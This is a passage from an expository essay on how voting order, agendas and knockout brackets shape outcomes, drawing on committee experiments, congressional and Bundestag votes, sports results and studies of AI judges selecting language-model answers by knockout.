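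The guarantee for a random bracket applies only while entrants do not know the draw. Once they know it, a pair's possible gain can be up to three times as large, so Schneider and colleagues suggest publishing the bracket as late as possible. They acknowledge that this inconveniences athletes and spectators and may reduce ticket sales. Because even the best rule leaves a possible gain of 1/3, they also expect that deterring match-fixing may require heavy penalties.

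### What a random draw does not cure

A random draw stops the organiser from choosing the order, but producers can still add copies. Suppose the judges are naive and B's producer adds a copy of C to the three-option cycle.

| Random procedure | Entries | A wins | B wins | C or its copy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sequence | A, B, C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Linear sequence | A, B, C, C′ | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
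| Bracket | A, B, C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bracket | A, B, C, C′ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

C's chance stays the same, while B's rises and A's falls. The effect is larger in the bracket because the winner now has to beat two opponents, and A beats only B. The bracket is therefore more vulnerable to copies here, although it protects better against thrown matches.

A random draw can also produce a poor winner. In the four-option committee, a random linear sequence elects D one time in twelve if the judges are naive, although every voter prefers B to D. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2019) notes that a random bracket can also choose a covered option. In the previous section, D won the eight-option bracket that included four weak options, even though B covers D.

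An organiser can also get around a random draw by repeating it in private until the result suits them. In the four-option committee, B wins one of the three possible brackets, so an organiser who knows the beats relation and can discard draws has an 87 percent chance of drawing that bracket within five attempts. To prevent this, the organiser has to hold the draw in public and accept the first result.

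## Laboratory experiments with committees and individual choosers

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut the options from hundreds of thousands of fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. The club asked Levine and Plott to devise an orderly voting procedure. They knew roughly what the other members preferred from earlier meetings and personal acquaintance, and they built an agenda that should lead to their own favourite fleet.

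The club chose that fleet, although another option was a Condorcet winner. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (Levine and Plott, 1977) reports the case, and *Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey, 2014) reviews it along with the laboratory work that followed.

A Condorcet winner would have survived any linear sequence of votes on complete fleets, whether members voted naively or looked ahead. But under Levine and Plott's agenda, members voted between groups of options, and an organiser can sometimes use such votes to defeat a Condorcet winner. Palfrey explains this kind of agenda with a choice among four restaurants, each either cheap or expensive and either Italian or American. Suppose three people rank them as follows.

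| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Expensive Italian | Cheap Italian | Cheap American | Expensive American |
| Voter 2 | Expensive American | Cheap Italian | Cheap American | Expensive Italian |
| Voter 3 | Cheap Italian | Cheap American | Expensive Italian | Expensive American |

The cheap Italian restaurant beats each of the others. If they vote on price first and each person backs the group that contains their favourite, voters 1 and 2 choose "expensive", and the expensive Italian restaurant then wins. If they vote on cuisine first, the cheap Italian restaurant wins.

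Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, assumed that members voting between groups of options used a mixture of three rules of thumb. Some back the group containing their favourite option, some avoid the one containing their least favourite, and some choose the group with the higher average value. The mixture matters to an organiser because it can change the result. If voters 1 and 2 avoided the group containing their least favourite option, they would both choose "cheap" in the vote on price, and the cheap Italian restaurant would win after all.

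### The laboratory follow-up

One successful vote could have been luck, so Plott and Levine tested their model in the laboratory. Committees of 21 chose among five options, and each member's payment depended on which option won. With these payments, A was a Condorcet winner, E lost to every other option, and B, C and D formed a cycle.

Members knew only their own payments. They were allowed to describe their preferences to each other, but not to mention amounts, make threats, promise side payments or take straw votes on later stages of the agenda.

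Plott and Levine used pilot sessions to estimate how common each rule of thumb was, and then designed agendas to produce particular winners. One agenda began with a vote on whether to keep A and B or to keep C, D and E. Forward-looking members who knew each other's preferences would have chosen A under every agenda, but the model predicted a different winner in most cases.

According to Palfrey, the model predicted the winner correctly under every agenda except one. Under that agenda A won, in the only committee that the experimenters had allowed to take a straw vote on later stages. This suggests that the organisers' control depended on members not knowing what the others wanted, though a single committee is weak evidence. The model also tended to underestimate the winning margins. Cohen and colleagues (1978) ran further experiments that also put one feature to the vote at a time, and got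 mostly similar results.

Palfrey argues that these experiments do not count against the theory of forward-looking voting, because the theory assumes that voters know each other's preferences. The experiments show how people vote when they lack this information, and how an organiser can take advantage of that.

### Looking ahead against four computers

Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, removed most of that uncertainty. Each five-member committee consisted of one person and four computer programs. The person saw the programs' preferences and knew that they would vote naively in every match. The committees used linear sequences of four, six or eight options, which required three, five or seven votes.

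The person therefore had to work out what would happen after each possible result, but did not have to guess anyone else's strategy. Voter 3 was in the same position in the earlier four-option committee when both other voters were naive.

At all three lengths, the naive result was more common than the forward-looking one. The forward-looking result was most common with six options, so longer sequences did not steadily reduce looking ahead. Longer sequences produced more results that fitted neither way of voting. Participants had practised without pay about five times on average, but those who practised more were no more likely to look ahead. Herzberg and Wilson concluded that their findings contradict the claim that forward-looking voting is ubiquitous.

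Each participant voted in only one paid sequence, so the experiment shows little about how they would vote with more experience. Palfrey also notes that telling participants the programs would vote naively may have encouraged them to vote naively too.

### Looking ahead after repeated votes

Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, used a simpler sequence and repeated it. Nine people, three of each type, voted between A and C, and then between the winner and B.

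| Type | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Naive vote, A against C | Forward-looking vote, A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A | C | C |
| 3 | B | A | C | A | A |

These preferences form a cycle. If everyone is naive, A wins the first vote by six to three and then loses to B, which type 1 members like least. If type 1 members look ahead, they vote for C in the first match, and C wins both votes. Only they have to vote against their preference, and none of Plott and Levine's rules of thumb would lead them to do so. If one of them votes for C in the first match, that is therefore good evidence of looking ahead, or at least of having learned from earlier rounds.

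Eckel and Holt ran eight sessions of ten rounds each. In the first round, none of the 24 type 1 members voted for C. Behavior in later rounds depended mainly on whether members kept the same preferences between rounds.

In five sessions, the experimenters reassigned members' preferences only after the committee chose C. Members did not know this rule. These sessions included ten runs in which preferences stayed the same for at least two rounds, and all ten ended with the committee choosing C. This happened whether or not members knew how many people were of each type.

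The design makes the ten-out-of-ten result less impressive than it sounds. Preferences changed only after a committee chose C, so a run could fail only if the session ran out of rounds. That could happen only to the last run in each session, or at most five runs. C also needs only two of the three type 1 members to win the first vote by five to four, so a committee can reach the forward-looking result while one of them remains naive. Palfrey reports that some participants never learned to look ahead.

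In the other three sessions, members received new preferences every round. Significantly fewer of them looked ahead, and C won only in sessions where the numbers of each type were public. Across the experiment, members looked ahead somewhat more often when this information was public, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eckel and Holt conclude that repeating the same preferences encouraged looking ahead more than public information did.

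Members may have learned this by trial and error rather than by backward induction. A type 1 member who votes for A and then sees B win has a reason to try C next time. Trial and error works best when the same person faces the same choice again, which could explain why learning was harder when preferences kept changing. Testing members on a new sequence could distinguish the two explanations, because backward induction would still work there but a habit of voting for C would not.

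### Organisers who make proposals

Palfrey counted only three experiments between the 1970s and 2014 on whether people look ahead in a fixed sequence of pairwise votes. Other researchers have studied organisers who can choose what to put to the vote.

In the simplest case, the organiser makes one proposal, and if it fails, the status quo stays. Suppose the status quo is a budget of zero and the median voter wants 50. If she judges budgets by their distance from her ideal, she will accept anything up to 100, so an organiser who wants a large budget can propose 100 and win. In the open procedure that Eavey and Miller (1984) used for comparison, where the organiser had no special power, committees usually chose the median voter's ideal.

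Eavey and Miller told the organiser every member's payments, while the other members knew only their own. The organisers obtained better results for themselves than in committees without an organiser, but they offered the other members much more than was necessary according to the theory. Organisers who could make further proposals after a defeat did about as well as those who had only one chance. Palfrey suggests that this may be because the members were free to argue and bargain before voting. He finds the same partial advantage in experiments where the right to propose passes between members.

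In Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, a designer could also steer group decisions towards his own preferences by structuring a committee with subcommittees, chairs and voting rules. The participants still considered the procedure fair, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody steered a decision. Fischbacher and Schudy point out that how much a chair can manipulate decisions depends on the institution's rules and the members' preferences.

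*Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a classroom exercise in which students vote under several agendas on which projects to fund. Together, the agendas produce a cycle and too much public spending. The students then discuss how to manipulate the result.

Tyszler and Schram, in *Information and Strategic Voting*, also studied preferences that could form cycles, but used plurality rule, under which voters choose among all three options in a single vote. They varied what voters knew about other people's preferences and how much each voter valued their second choice. Strategic voting occurred, which supports the idea that people sometimes vote against their first preference, but the experiment did not test whether they can plan through a series of matches.

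### Choosing among identical wines

A single person can run a knockout in their head by comparing each new option with their current favourite. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues tested for order effects in such choices with 142 people in Ontario, who received $5 or course credit. Each person tasted two, three, four or five samples of wine and then named a favourite. The participants expected different wines of the same grape variety, but all the samples were the same wine.

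People chose the first sample more often than the second or third at every list length, even though the samples were identical. With two samples, about 70 percent chose the first. With four or five, people also chose the last sample more often than those just before it.

Mantonakis and colleagues divided participants into 73 people who knew little about wine and 69 who knew more. Both groups favoured the first sample. Only the more knowledgeable group also showed a clear preference for the last one, and only when there were four or five samples. The researchers suggest that these people were more persistent in comparing each new wine with their favourite.

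They explain the results with a model in which each new wine has a 30 percent chance of replacing the current favourite. The basic model gives these chances of being the final choice:

| Samples | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

This is a linear sequence in which the survivor has an advantage in every match, which reduces the usual benefit of entering late. The model also predicts a small advantage for the last of three wines among knowledgeable tasters, which Mantonakis and colleagues did not find. They report that the model otherwise fits almost perfectly if wines that become favourites later in the list are harder to replace.

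The evidence for an advantage in last place is weaker than the evidence for first place. It comes from 19 knowledgeable people who tasted four samples and 21 who tasted five. About six people in each group, or 30 percent, chose the last sample, while equal chances would give about five in the first group and four in the second. The statistical tests show that choices were uneven across positions, but the popularity of the first sample could account for much of that. Participants reported only their final favourite, so the series of comparisons is inferred from their choices.

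Li and Epley (2009) offer another possible explanation in *When the best appears to be saved for last*. They argue that as memories of earlier options fade, people judge those options as closer to average. This would make good options seem worse over time and bad ones better, so later options should have an advantage when all the options are good, and earlier ones when all are bad.

Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (*In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options*, 2018) looked for position effects outside the laboratory, where people have many other sources of information about what they are drinking. They found that people who tasted a long series of whiskies favoured the last one.

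None of these explanations involves a cycle, which requires a fixed preference within each pair. The wines were identical, so the tasters had no such preferences and any advantage had to come from position. The favoured position can also differ, since a three-option cycle with naive judges favours the last entrant, whereas the wine tasters most consistently favoured the first.

When the wines differ, a researcher could separate cyclic preferences from position effects by asking people to taste each pair on its own in both orders. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A regardless of which comes first, they have cyclic preferences. If they prefer whichever wine comes first, position is influencing their choice. A single tasting of the whole list cannot distinguish these cases because each new wine is tasted after the current favourite, so changing the order of the matches also changes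 the order within pairs.

### Preferences set by payment

The committee experiments avoid this problem by using payments to give participants known preferences over abstract options. Palfrey emphasises that researchers can then change one rule at a time and attribute any difference in results to that change. This is harder with historical records, because two legislatures that use different procedures usually differ in many other ways. The flying club vote has the same weakness, since nobody could repeat the meeting with another agenda.

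Payments do not control everything that participants care about. In another experiment by Eavey and Miller, theory predicted that committees would choose an option that no group had both the power and the desire to replace. Eight of the ten committees instead chose an option that gave everyone a reasonable payment. Concern for fairness may explain this, but Salant and Goodstein (1990) suggested that members ignore small differences in payment, and their model also fits the results. Either way, a beats relation calculated from payments can be a poor guide to how a committee will vote, because it records who earns more from each option but not how much more.

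Experimenters also assign participants preferences that will make the tests informative. Eckel and Holt gave all eight of their committees preferences that produced a majority cycle, because naive and forward-looking voting would otherwise have led to the same winner. Since experimenters decide how often cycles occur in such studies, researchers need evidence from groups with their own preferences to estimate how often order could change a real decision.

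## Records of parliaments and sports competitions

### How often cycles occur among voters

Van Deemen's 2014 survey, *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, brings together 37 studies of 265 real elections, large and small. The studies found a cycle in 25 of the elections, or 9.4 percent. This figure probably overstates how common cycles are, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without.

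Counts that cover whole collections of ballots or polls avoid much of this bias.

| Source of the rankings | Voters in each contest | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 883 three-candidate contests extracted from Electoral Reform Society ballots | 350 to 1,957 | 0.7% |
| Ratings of politicians in the American National Election Studies, 1970–2004 | 759 to 2,521 | 0.4% |
| Non-political polls on Andrew Myers's online voting service | At least 10 | 17% |
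| The same service | At least 100 | 2.1% |
| The same service | At least 300 | 1.2% |
| 189 ranked elections in the United States, 2004–2022 | Varies | 0.5% (one election) |

Cycles are rare in large electorates, much rarer than if people ranked options at random. They are more common in small groups, which are also the groups most likely to decide by a sequence of pairwise votes. If voters rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle rises from 5.6 percent with three voters to almost 8.8 percent with very large numbers of voters. The chance also grows quickly with the number of options. In simulations with 25 voters who ranked options at random, it was 8.4 percent with three options and 47.5 percent with ten.

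Some real cycles depend on very few votes. In a 2022 election for a school board seat in Oakland, California, one of the three majorities in the cycle was 11,370 to 11,322.

These figures come mostly from elections in which the candidates did not enter to create a cycle. Legislators, however, can write new options during a debate. The political scientist William Riker argued that those who are about to lose can deliberately create a cycle by introducing a second issue that divides the majority. His best-known example concerns federal money for schools.

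### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help states pay for new schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat representing Harlem, proposed denying the money to any state that did not comply with the Supreme Court's decisions against school segregation. The House voted first on his amendment and then on the bill, so the status quo of no federal aid entered the sequence last. Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* shows that the amendment passed by 225 votes to 192. The House then rejected the amended bill.

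Riker divided the House into three groups and reconstructed their preferences, as Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) describes.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

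Any two groups could outvote the third, so the amended bill would beat the original, the original would beat having no bill, and having no bill would beat the amended bill. If everyone voted naively, the amendment would pass and the bill would then fail. Northern Democrats could have saved the original bill by voting against the amendment, although they agreed with it. Political scientists call an amendment that makes a bill fail in this way a killer amendment.

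Riker also offered a different explanation, in which opponents of school aid voted against their own preference between the two versions of the bill. If the Republicans preferred the original bill to the amended one but preferred no bill to either, they could vote for the amendment in order to defeat the bill later. An article in the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan describes such a group among the supporters of the amendments Powell offered to several bills in the 1950s. They were mostly fiscally conservative northern Republicans who knew that a civil rights amendment would doom a general aid bill. On this account there was no cycle. The original bill was a Condorcet winner, and it lost because some members anticipated the final vote while the northern Democrats did not.

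Krehbiel and Rivers (1990) and Gilmour (2001) questioned whether Powell's amendment caused the bill to fail. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, both challenged Riker's assumption that most southern Democrats supported the bill before it was amended. If enough of them opposed federal aid in any form, the original bill would have failed too.

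| Explanation | Original bill against no bill | Condorcet winner | Effect of the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle with naive voting | Original bill wins | None | Sinks the bill |
| Republicans vote tactically | Original bill wins | Original bill | Sinks the bill |
| Too few southern Democrats want aid | No bill wins | No bill | Does not change the result |

All three explanations fit the two recorded votes. The House never voted between the original bill and no bill, and a Republican vote for the amendment could reflect support for integration or opposition to school aid. Researchers have to infer members' preferences from the same votes they are trying to explain, so they need other evidence to choose among the explanations.

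William & Mary's *A peek behind democracy's closed doors* describes the "whip counts" that party leaders make before important votes, in which they mark each member as "yes", "leaning yes", "no", "leaning no" or "undecided". Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues found a whip count for the school bill that listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to pass easily.

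This is good evidence against the view that the bill was already lost, although members may have told their leaders what the leaders wanted to hear. Evans and colleagues conclude that there was a cycle, but a cycle requires that the Republicans really preferred the amended bill to the original, and a count of Democrats cannot show that. The Republican counts they collected begin only in 1975. Evans's *Whip Counts* provides data from more than 650 counts, so researchers can look for the same kind of evidence on other bills.

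In *Farquharson and Fenno*, Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985) point to voters at home to explain why northern Democrats helped to defeat the original bill even if it could have passed. A northern member who tried to save the bill by voting against the amendment would have had to explain a vote that looked like support for segregation. In their model, members weigh their beliefs about opinion in the legislature against their beliefs about opinion in their constituency. This could explain why some members apparently voted strategically on the amendment while others, equally able to do so, did not.

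Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, objects that legislators who had failed to vote strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 did vote strategically in 1957, when the same issues came up again. Their constituents therefore cannot have made strategic voting impossible. One answer is that the legislators had learned from seeing the bill fail, as some participants did in Eckel and Holt's repeated committee votes. But that would make inexperience, rather than pressure from constituents, the main reason for the 1956 result.

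Krehbiel and Rivers suggest that members may have been unsure of each other's preferences. But the general danger to the bill was public knowledge. Months before the vote, *The Powell Amendment*, in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, predicted that the amendment would probably kill any chance of school aid because southern senators would block the amended bill after it passed the House. Members could therefore have foreseen the bill's defeat without expecting it to happen in the House.

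Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched for other killer amendments in the House between 1953 and 2004. Of the 134 bills and resolutions that the House rejected in recorded final votes, members had amended only 26 by an earlier recorded vote. For each of these, they used scores that place members on two scales according to their voting records to check whether the amendment and the final vote divided members along different lines, as they should if the amendment had introduced a second issue. They rated only the Powell amendment "likely" on these tests. They rated amendments to seven other bills "possible" and, after examining the circumstances of each, concluded that four new cases also appeared to be killers.

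Five cases in 52 years suggest that the tactic rarely works on the House floor. The search could not have found bills that party leaders kept from a vote because they feared such an amendment. The search also relies on voting-record scores, which are calculated on the assumption that members vote naively, so tactical votes can distort the scores used to detect them.

### Voting on the extremes first

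A parliament can choose a voting order that gives its members less reason to vote tactically. Kleiner and Moldovanu, in *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, study options that lie along a single line, such as budgets from smallest to largest. They assume that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The median voter's favourite is then a Condorcet winner, as in the earlier example of a single budget.

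Naive voters would elect that option in any linear sequence. But members may not want to vote naively, as in this committee.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Low | Middle | High |
| Voter 2 | Middle | High | Low |
| Voter 3 | High | Middle | Low |

Suppose the committee first votes between Low and Middle, and High enters last. If everyone votes naively, Middle wins. But if voter 3, who ranks High first and Low last, supports Low in the first vote, Low eliminates Middle and then loses to High.

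This tactic is risky when members do not know each other's preferences. For example, if voter 2 ranked Low above High, Low would win. Kleiner and Moldovanu show that a Condorcet winner can lose when members take such risks.

Voter 3 has no reason to do this if the first vote is between Low and High, because Middle beats whichever survives. Voter 2 can also vote naively without knowing what the others want. Voter 2's choice between Low and High matters only if the other two voters split, and in that case the supporter of the losing option will join voter 2 in choosing Middle.

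Kleiner and Moldovanu generalise this result to any number of options. When preferences are single-peaked, voting naively at every stage is the best response to other naive voters, whatever their preferences turn out to be, if the procedure meets two conditions. Each vote in a linear sequence must be between the two most extreme options left, and moving further towards either extreme must never require a smaller majority than before. A constant simple majority meets the second condition, and the Condorcet winner then always wins.

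The same idea applies to parliaments that vote on one proposal at a time and adopt the first to win a majority. At each step, they should vote on one of the two most extreme proposals left. Kleiner and Moldovanu reproduce a classification of parliaments that Rasch published in 2000.

| Procedure | Vote on the extremes first | Follow another rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear sequence | Finland | Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
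| One proposal at a time | Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, European Parliament | Belgium, Czech Republic, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovakia |

In Germany, the lower house, the Bundestag, follows the rule by custom. The upper house, the Bundesrat, has it in its standing orders, where a proposal's extremeness is measured by its distance from the status quo. Someone still has to judge that distance, which gives the organiser some influence. In the US Congress, the status quo enters last even when it is an extreme option.

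The Bundestag followed the extremes-first rule in 2008 when it voted, without party discipline, on four proposals for stem cell research. One would have banned the research, another would have kept the existing limit of 40 imported cell lines, a third would have allowed about 500 lines, and the last would have removed the limit. The Bundestag first rejected full liberalisation and then the ban. It chose the 500-line proposal over the existing limit by 346 votes to 228.

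When members vote on proposals one at a time, a naive voter supports a proposal only if it is their favourite among those left. Kleiner and Moldovanu found that 539 of the 546 members who voted yes or no in all three rounds voted consistently with naive voting and single-peaked preferences.

| Favourite proposal, inferred from the three votes | Members |
|---|---|
| Ban | 115 |
| Keep the limit of 40 lines | 97 |
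| Allow about 500 lines | 211 |
| Remove the limit | 116 |

The median of these 539 members favoured the 500-line proposal, so the Condorcet winner won. The theory predicts that members who looked ahead would have had no reason to vote differently, so the result does not show that the members were naive. Kleiner and Moldovanu suggest that this may be one reason researchers seldom detect strategic voting in legislatures.

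The figures also show that order could have changed the result without a cycle. If the Bundestag had voted on the 500-line proposal first, only 211 of the 539 would have supported it under naive voting, so it would have failed and one of the other three would have won. The rarity of cycles therefore does not limit the effect of order under this procedure, although it does in a linear sequence.

### When a compromise comes too early

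When the upper chamber of the Swiss parliament debated married women's pensions, it voted first between a radical and a moderate reform, rather than between the two extremes, the radical reform and the status quo. The radical reform won by 24 votes to 19, then lost to the status quo by 30 to 13. If preferences were single-peaked, anyone who preferred the radical reform to the moderate one would also have preferred it to the status quo, so at least 11 of the 24 members who backed it in the first vote must have done so tactically. In a 1998 study of the decision, Senti concluded that the moderate reform was the Condorcet winner.

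This evidence is stronger than the vote totals on the Powell amendment, because the Swiss totals cannot fit naive voting if preferences were single-peaked. But naive voting could have produced the same totals if some members thought a half-measure worse than either alternative. The claim that members voted tactically therefore depends on Senti's evidence about what they wanted.

Tactical voting can also leave members with the result they like least. Bjurulf and Niemi (1978) describe a Swedish decision about whether to give a riflemen's association 500,000 crowns, 470,000 or nothing. The Social Democrats wanted to give nothing and liked the larger grant least. In one chamber, after members had rejected giving nothing, 36 of the 39 Social Democrats abstained from the vote between the two grants, and the larger grant won by 37 votes to 32. The other chamber had chosen to give nothing, so the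 two chambers voted jointly between the larger grant and no grant, and the larger grant won by 197 to 168. The 36 abstainers could have sent the smaller grant to the joint vote instead by voting for it.

Some institutions cannot leave the moderate option until last. The US Supreme Court must decide whether to hear a case before deciding it. Refusing to hear it leaves the lower court's ruling in place without making it a national precedent, which is often a compromise between upholding and reversing it. Four of the nine judges can agree to hear a case, but five must agree on the result. A judge who dislikes a ruling may therefore vote against hearing the case for fear that a majority will uphold it. Caldeira and colleagues (1999) identified 18 cases that the court declined to hear in 1982 for such defensive reasons, although naive voting should have led it to accept them.

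### Bonn or Berlin

In June 1991 the Bundestag had to decide where the parliament and government of reunified Germany should sit. It considered four motions, some of which would have divided the two institutions between Bonn and Berlin. Members first rejected a compromise that would have put the parliament in Berlin and left the government in Bonn. In the final vote they chose between a Bonn motion and a Berlin motion, and Berlin won by 338 votes to 320.

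Kleiner and Moldovanu describe Bonn as the likely Condorcet winner, but this is hard to reconcile with the last vote, in which members had no tactical reason to vote against their preference.

The order may have mattered more for the compromise. When it came first, naive members would have supported it only if they preferred it to every other motion. If it had come last, after separate votes on Bonn and Berlin, it would have won unless one of the cities got a majority. Supporters of each city might have voted against the other, hoping to keep at least part of the capital. Whether enough of them would have done so depends on their second choices, which the ballots did not record.

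### Match results in sport

Every team in a sports league plays every other team, which avoids one problem with parliamentary records. Researchers can therefore use a season's results to work out which teams would have won a knockout under some draw. *Empirical Evaluation of Real World Tournaments* did this with results from English and German football and men's professional tennis. A computer could easily tell whether a given competitor had a winning bracket, so NP-hardness offered little protection against an organiser with real results.

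One group at the 1994 football World Cup shows how much such an organiser could do. Ireland beat Italy, Italy beat Norway, Norway beat Mexico, and Mexico beat Ireland. The other two matches were draws, and all four teams finished level on points. Suppose they had played a knockout with the same results.

| First round | Final |
|---|---|
| Ireland beats Italy, Norway beats Mexico | Ireland against Norway |
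| Italy beats Norway, Mexico beats Ireland | Italy against Mexico |

The organiser could have chosen which pair reached the final. Both of those matches were draws in the group, so any of the four teams could have won the knockout after a penalty shoot-out.

A single match result is weak evidence about who would win a rematch. If four evenly matched teams all play each other and there are no ties, the chance that no team wins all three of its matches is one half, so cycles are common by chance alone. Counting after the fact how many teams could have won under some bracket exaggerates what an organiser could have achieved beforehand.

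Before the matches, the organiser knows at most the odds of each one. To measure an organiser's real influence, researchers would need to estimate these odds from information available before the draw and use them to compare the brackets that the rules allowed.

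## Measurements of AI judges in knockout selection

Engineers can have an AI judge compare the same two answers under identical conditions as often as they like, which is impossible with a football match. They can estimate the odds of every match in a knockout and rerun the whole knockout under a different draw.

A language model can write different answers to the same question because its output is partly random. If each answer is correct with probability 0.4, independently of the others, at least one of eight answers will be correct 98 percent of the time. In knockout selection, the judge model has the difficult task of finding a correct answer.

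Guan and Du gave their judges only the question, the two answers and an instruction for comparing them. The judges had no information about the rest of the draw, so they could not look ahead and were naive by construction.

Some systems use a general-purpose model as the judge, while others train one for the task. Guan and Du describe two trained judges. Pair Judge RM was trained on the PairJudge-432K dataset and selects solutions to mathematics problems by knockout. Reward Reasoning Models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Their developers combined the verdicts either in a knockout or by comparing every pair and calculating Elo ratings.

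### A guarantee and its assumptions

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved that engineers can make a knockout as reliable as they like if two assumptions hold for the question. The model must have a nonzero chance of writing a correct answer, and whenever a correct answer meets an incorrect one, the judge must pick the correct one with a probability above one half.

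The proof is based on how the share of correct answers changes from round to round. Let *p* be the probability that an answer entering a round is correct, and *q* the probability that the judge picks a correct answer over an incorrect one. The winner of a match is correct if both answers are, which has probability *p*², or if only one is and the judge picks it, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*. The sum equals *p* + (2*q* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*). This is larger than *p* whenever *q* is above one half, so the probability that an answer is correct rises with each round.

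For example, suppose the model is right 20 percent of the time and the judge 70 percent of the time, with one comparison per match.

| Answers | Rounds | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 8 | 3 | 43% |
| 64 | 6 | 72% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 94% |

Engineers can also repeat each comparison *k* times and let the majority decide. Chen and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is then at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ × exp(−2*k*(*q* − ½)²), where *p* is now the model's chance of writing a correct answer. The first term is the chance that none of the answers is correct, and the second limits the chance that wrong verdicts keep a correct answer from winning. With 64 answers and 100 comparisons per match, the bound is 0.2 percent in the same example. This takes 6,364 requests to the models, compared with 2,047 for the last row of the table.

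Chen and colleagues draw the pairs at random, but the guarantee holds for any draw. With enough comparisons, every correct answer almost certainly beats every incorrect one. The top cycle then contains only correct answers, so a correct answer wins under any bracket, even one designed to make a wrong answer win. The bracket can still determine which correct answer wins.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with open models from 2024. When two models shared the writing and judging, accuracy rose from 45 percent with one answer to 55 percent with 64 answers. The theorem does not guarantee 100 percent accuracy on a whole test, because some questions will violate its assumptions.

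Chen and colleagues therefore selected the questions on which some but not all answers were correct and the judge had seemed better than chance. On fresh runs with these questions, accuracy rose from 55 to 80 percent and then levelled off. They attribute the remaining errors to their approximate estimate of the judge's accuracy.

### When a judge keeps making the same mistake

The second assumption is strong because it must hold for every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. Suppose the judge picks one persuasive wrong answer over a correct one 60 percent of the time. Taking a majority vote over repeated comparisons then lowers the correct answer's chance of winning from 40 percent with one comparison to 32 percent with five and about 2 percent with 101.

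Writing more answers can also lower accuracy. If 2 percent of answers contain an error so persuasive that they beat every other answer, at least one such answer appears in 15 percent of fields of eight and 73 percent of fields of 64.

Chen and colleagues propose a league as an alternative. Each answer is compared with several others drawn at random, and the one with the highest share of wins is the final answer. For the league to work, some correct answers must have a higher average win rate than any incorrect answer, which can be true even if the judge consistently gets certain pairs wrong.

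Neither format is always safer, as two examples show. In both, 10 percent of answers are correct, 10 percent are persuasive but wrong, and 80 percent are plainly wrong. When two answers of the same kind are compared, each is equally likely to win.

| Judge's verdicts | Average win rate, correct | Average win rate, persuasive | Average win rate, plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beats plainly wrong, which beats persuasive, which beats correct | 85% | 15% | 50% |
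| Correct beats any wrong answer 60% of the time; persuasive beats plainly wrong 95% of the time | 59% | 85% | 45% |

With the verdicts in the first row, the league finds a correct answer, but a knockout may not. The verdicts form a cycle, so an organiser could eliminate every correct answer in the first round by pairing each with a persuasive wrong one. With the verdicts in the second row, the league picks a persuasive wrong answer because it beats weak opponents so easily, whereas a knockout with enough comparisons per match picks a correct one.

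In Chen and colleagues' tests, the knockout and league formats differed little. The league's accuracy stopped improving once each of the 16 answers had been compared with four or five others, so comparing every possible pair was unnecessary.

Guan and Du's results suggest that a judge's answers to a repeated question share mistakes. The instructions to their five judges included looking for calculation errors and checking how a solution handles special cases. For comparison, they asked a judge only which solution was better, once or five times per match. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions, and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them.

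| Competition problems | One general question | Same general question five times | Five different instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, a US mathematics examination | 66.67% | 69.33% | 82.67% |
| HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament | 27.96% | 31.18% | 39.78% |

Asking the same question five times added about three percentage points, while using five different instructions added 16 on AIME and 12 on HMMT. This would be expected if a judge tends to repeat its mistakes, but a simpler possible explanation is that the specific instructions were better questions to begin with.

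Even varied instructions may not help a judge that lacks the necessary knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that knockouts improved accuracy in engineering for every model they compared, but the gains were less consistent in philosophy. They suggest that a judge can find an error by comparing two chains of reasoning, but that this helps little when the answer depends on a fact the judge lacks.

### Eight answers under five random brackets

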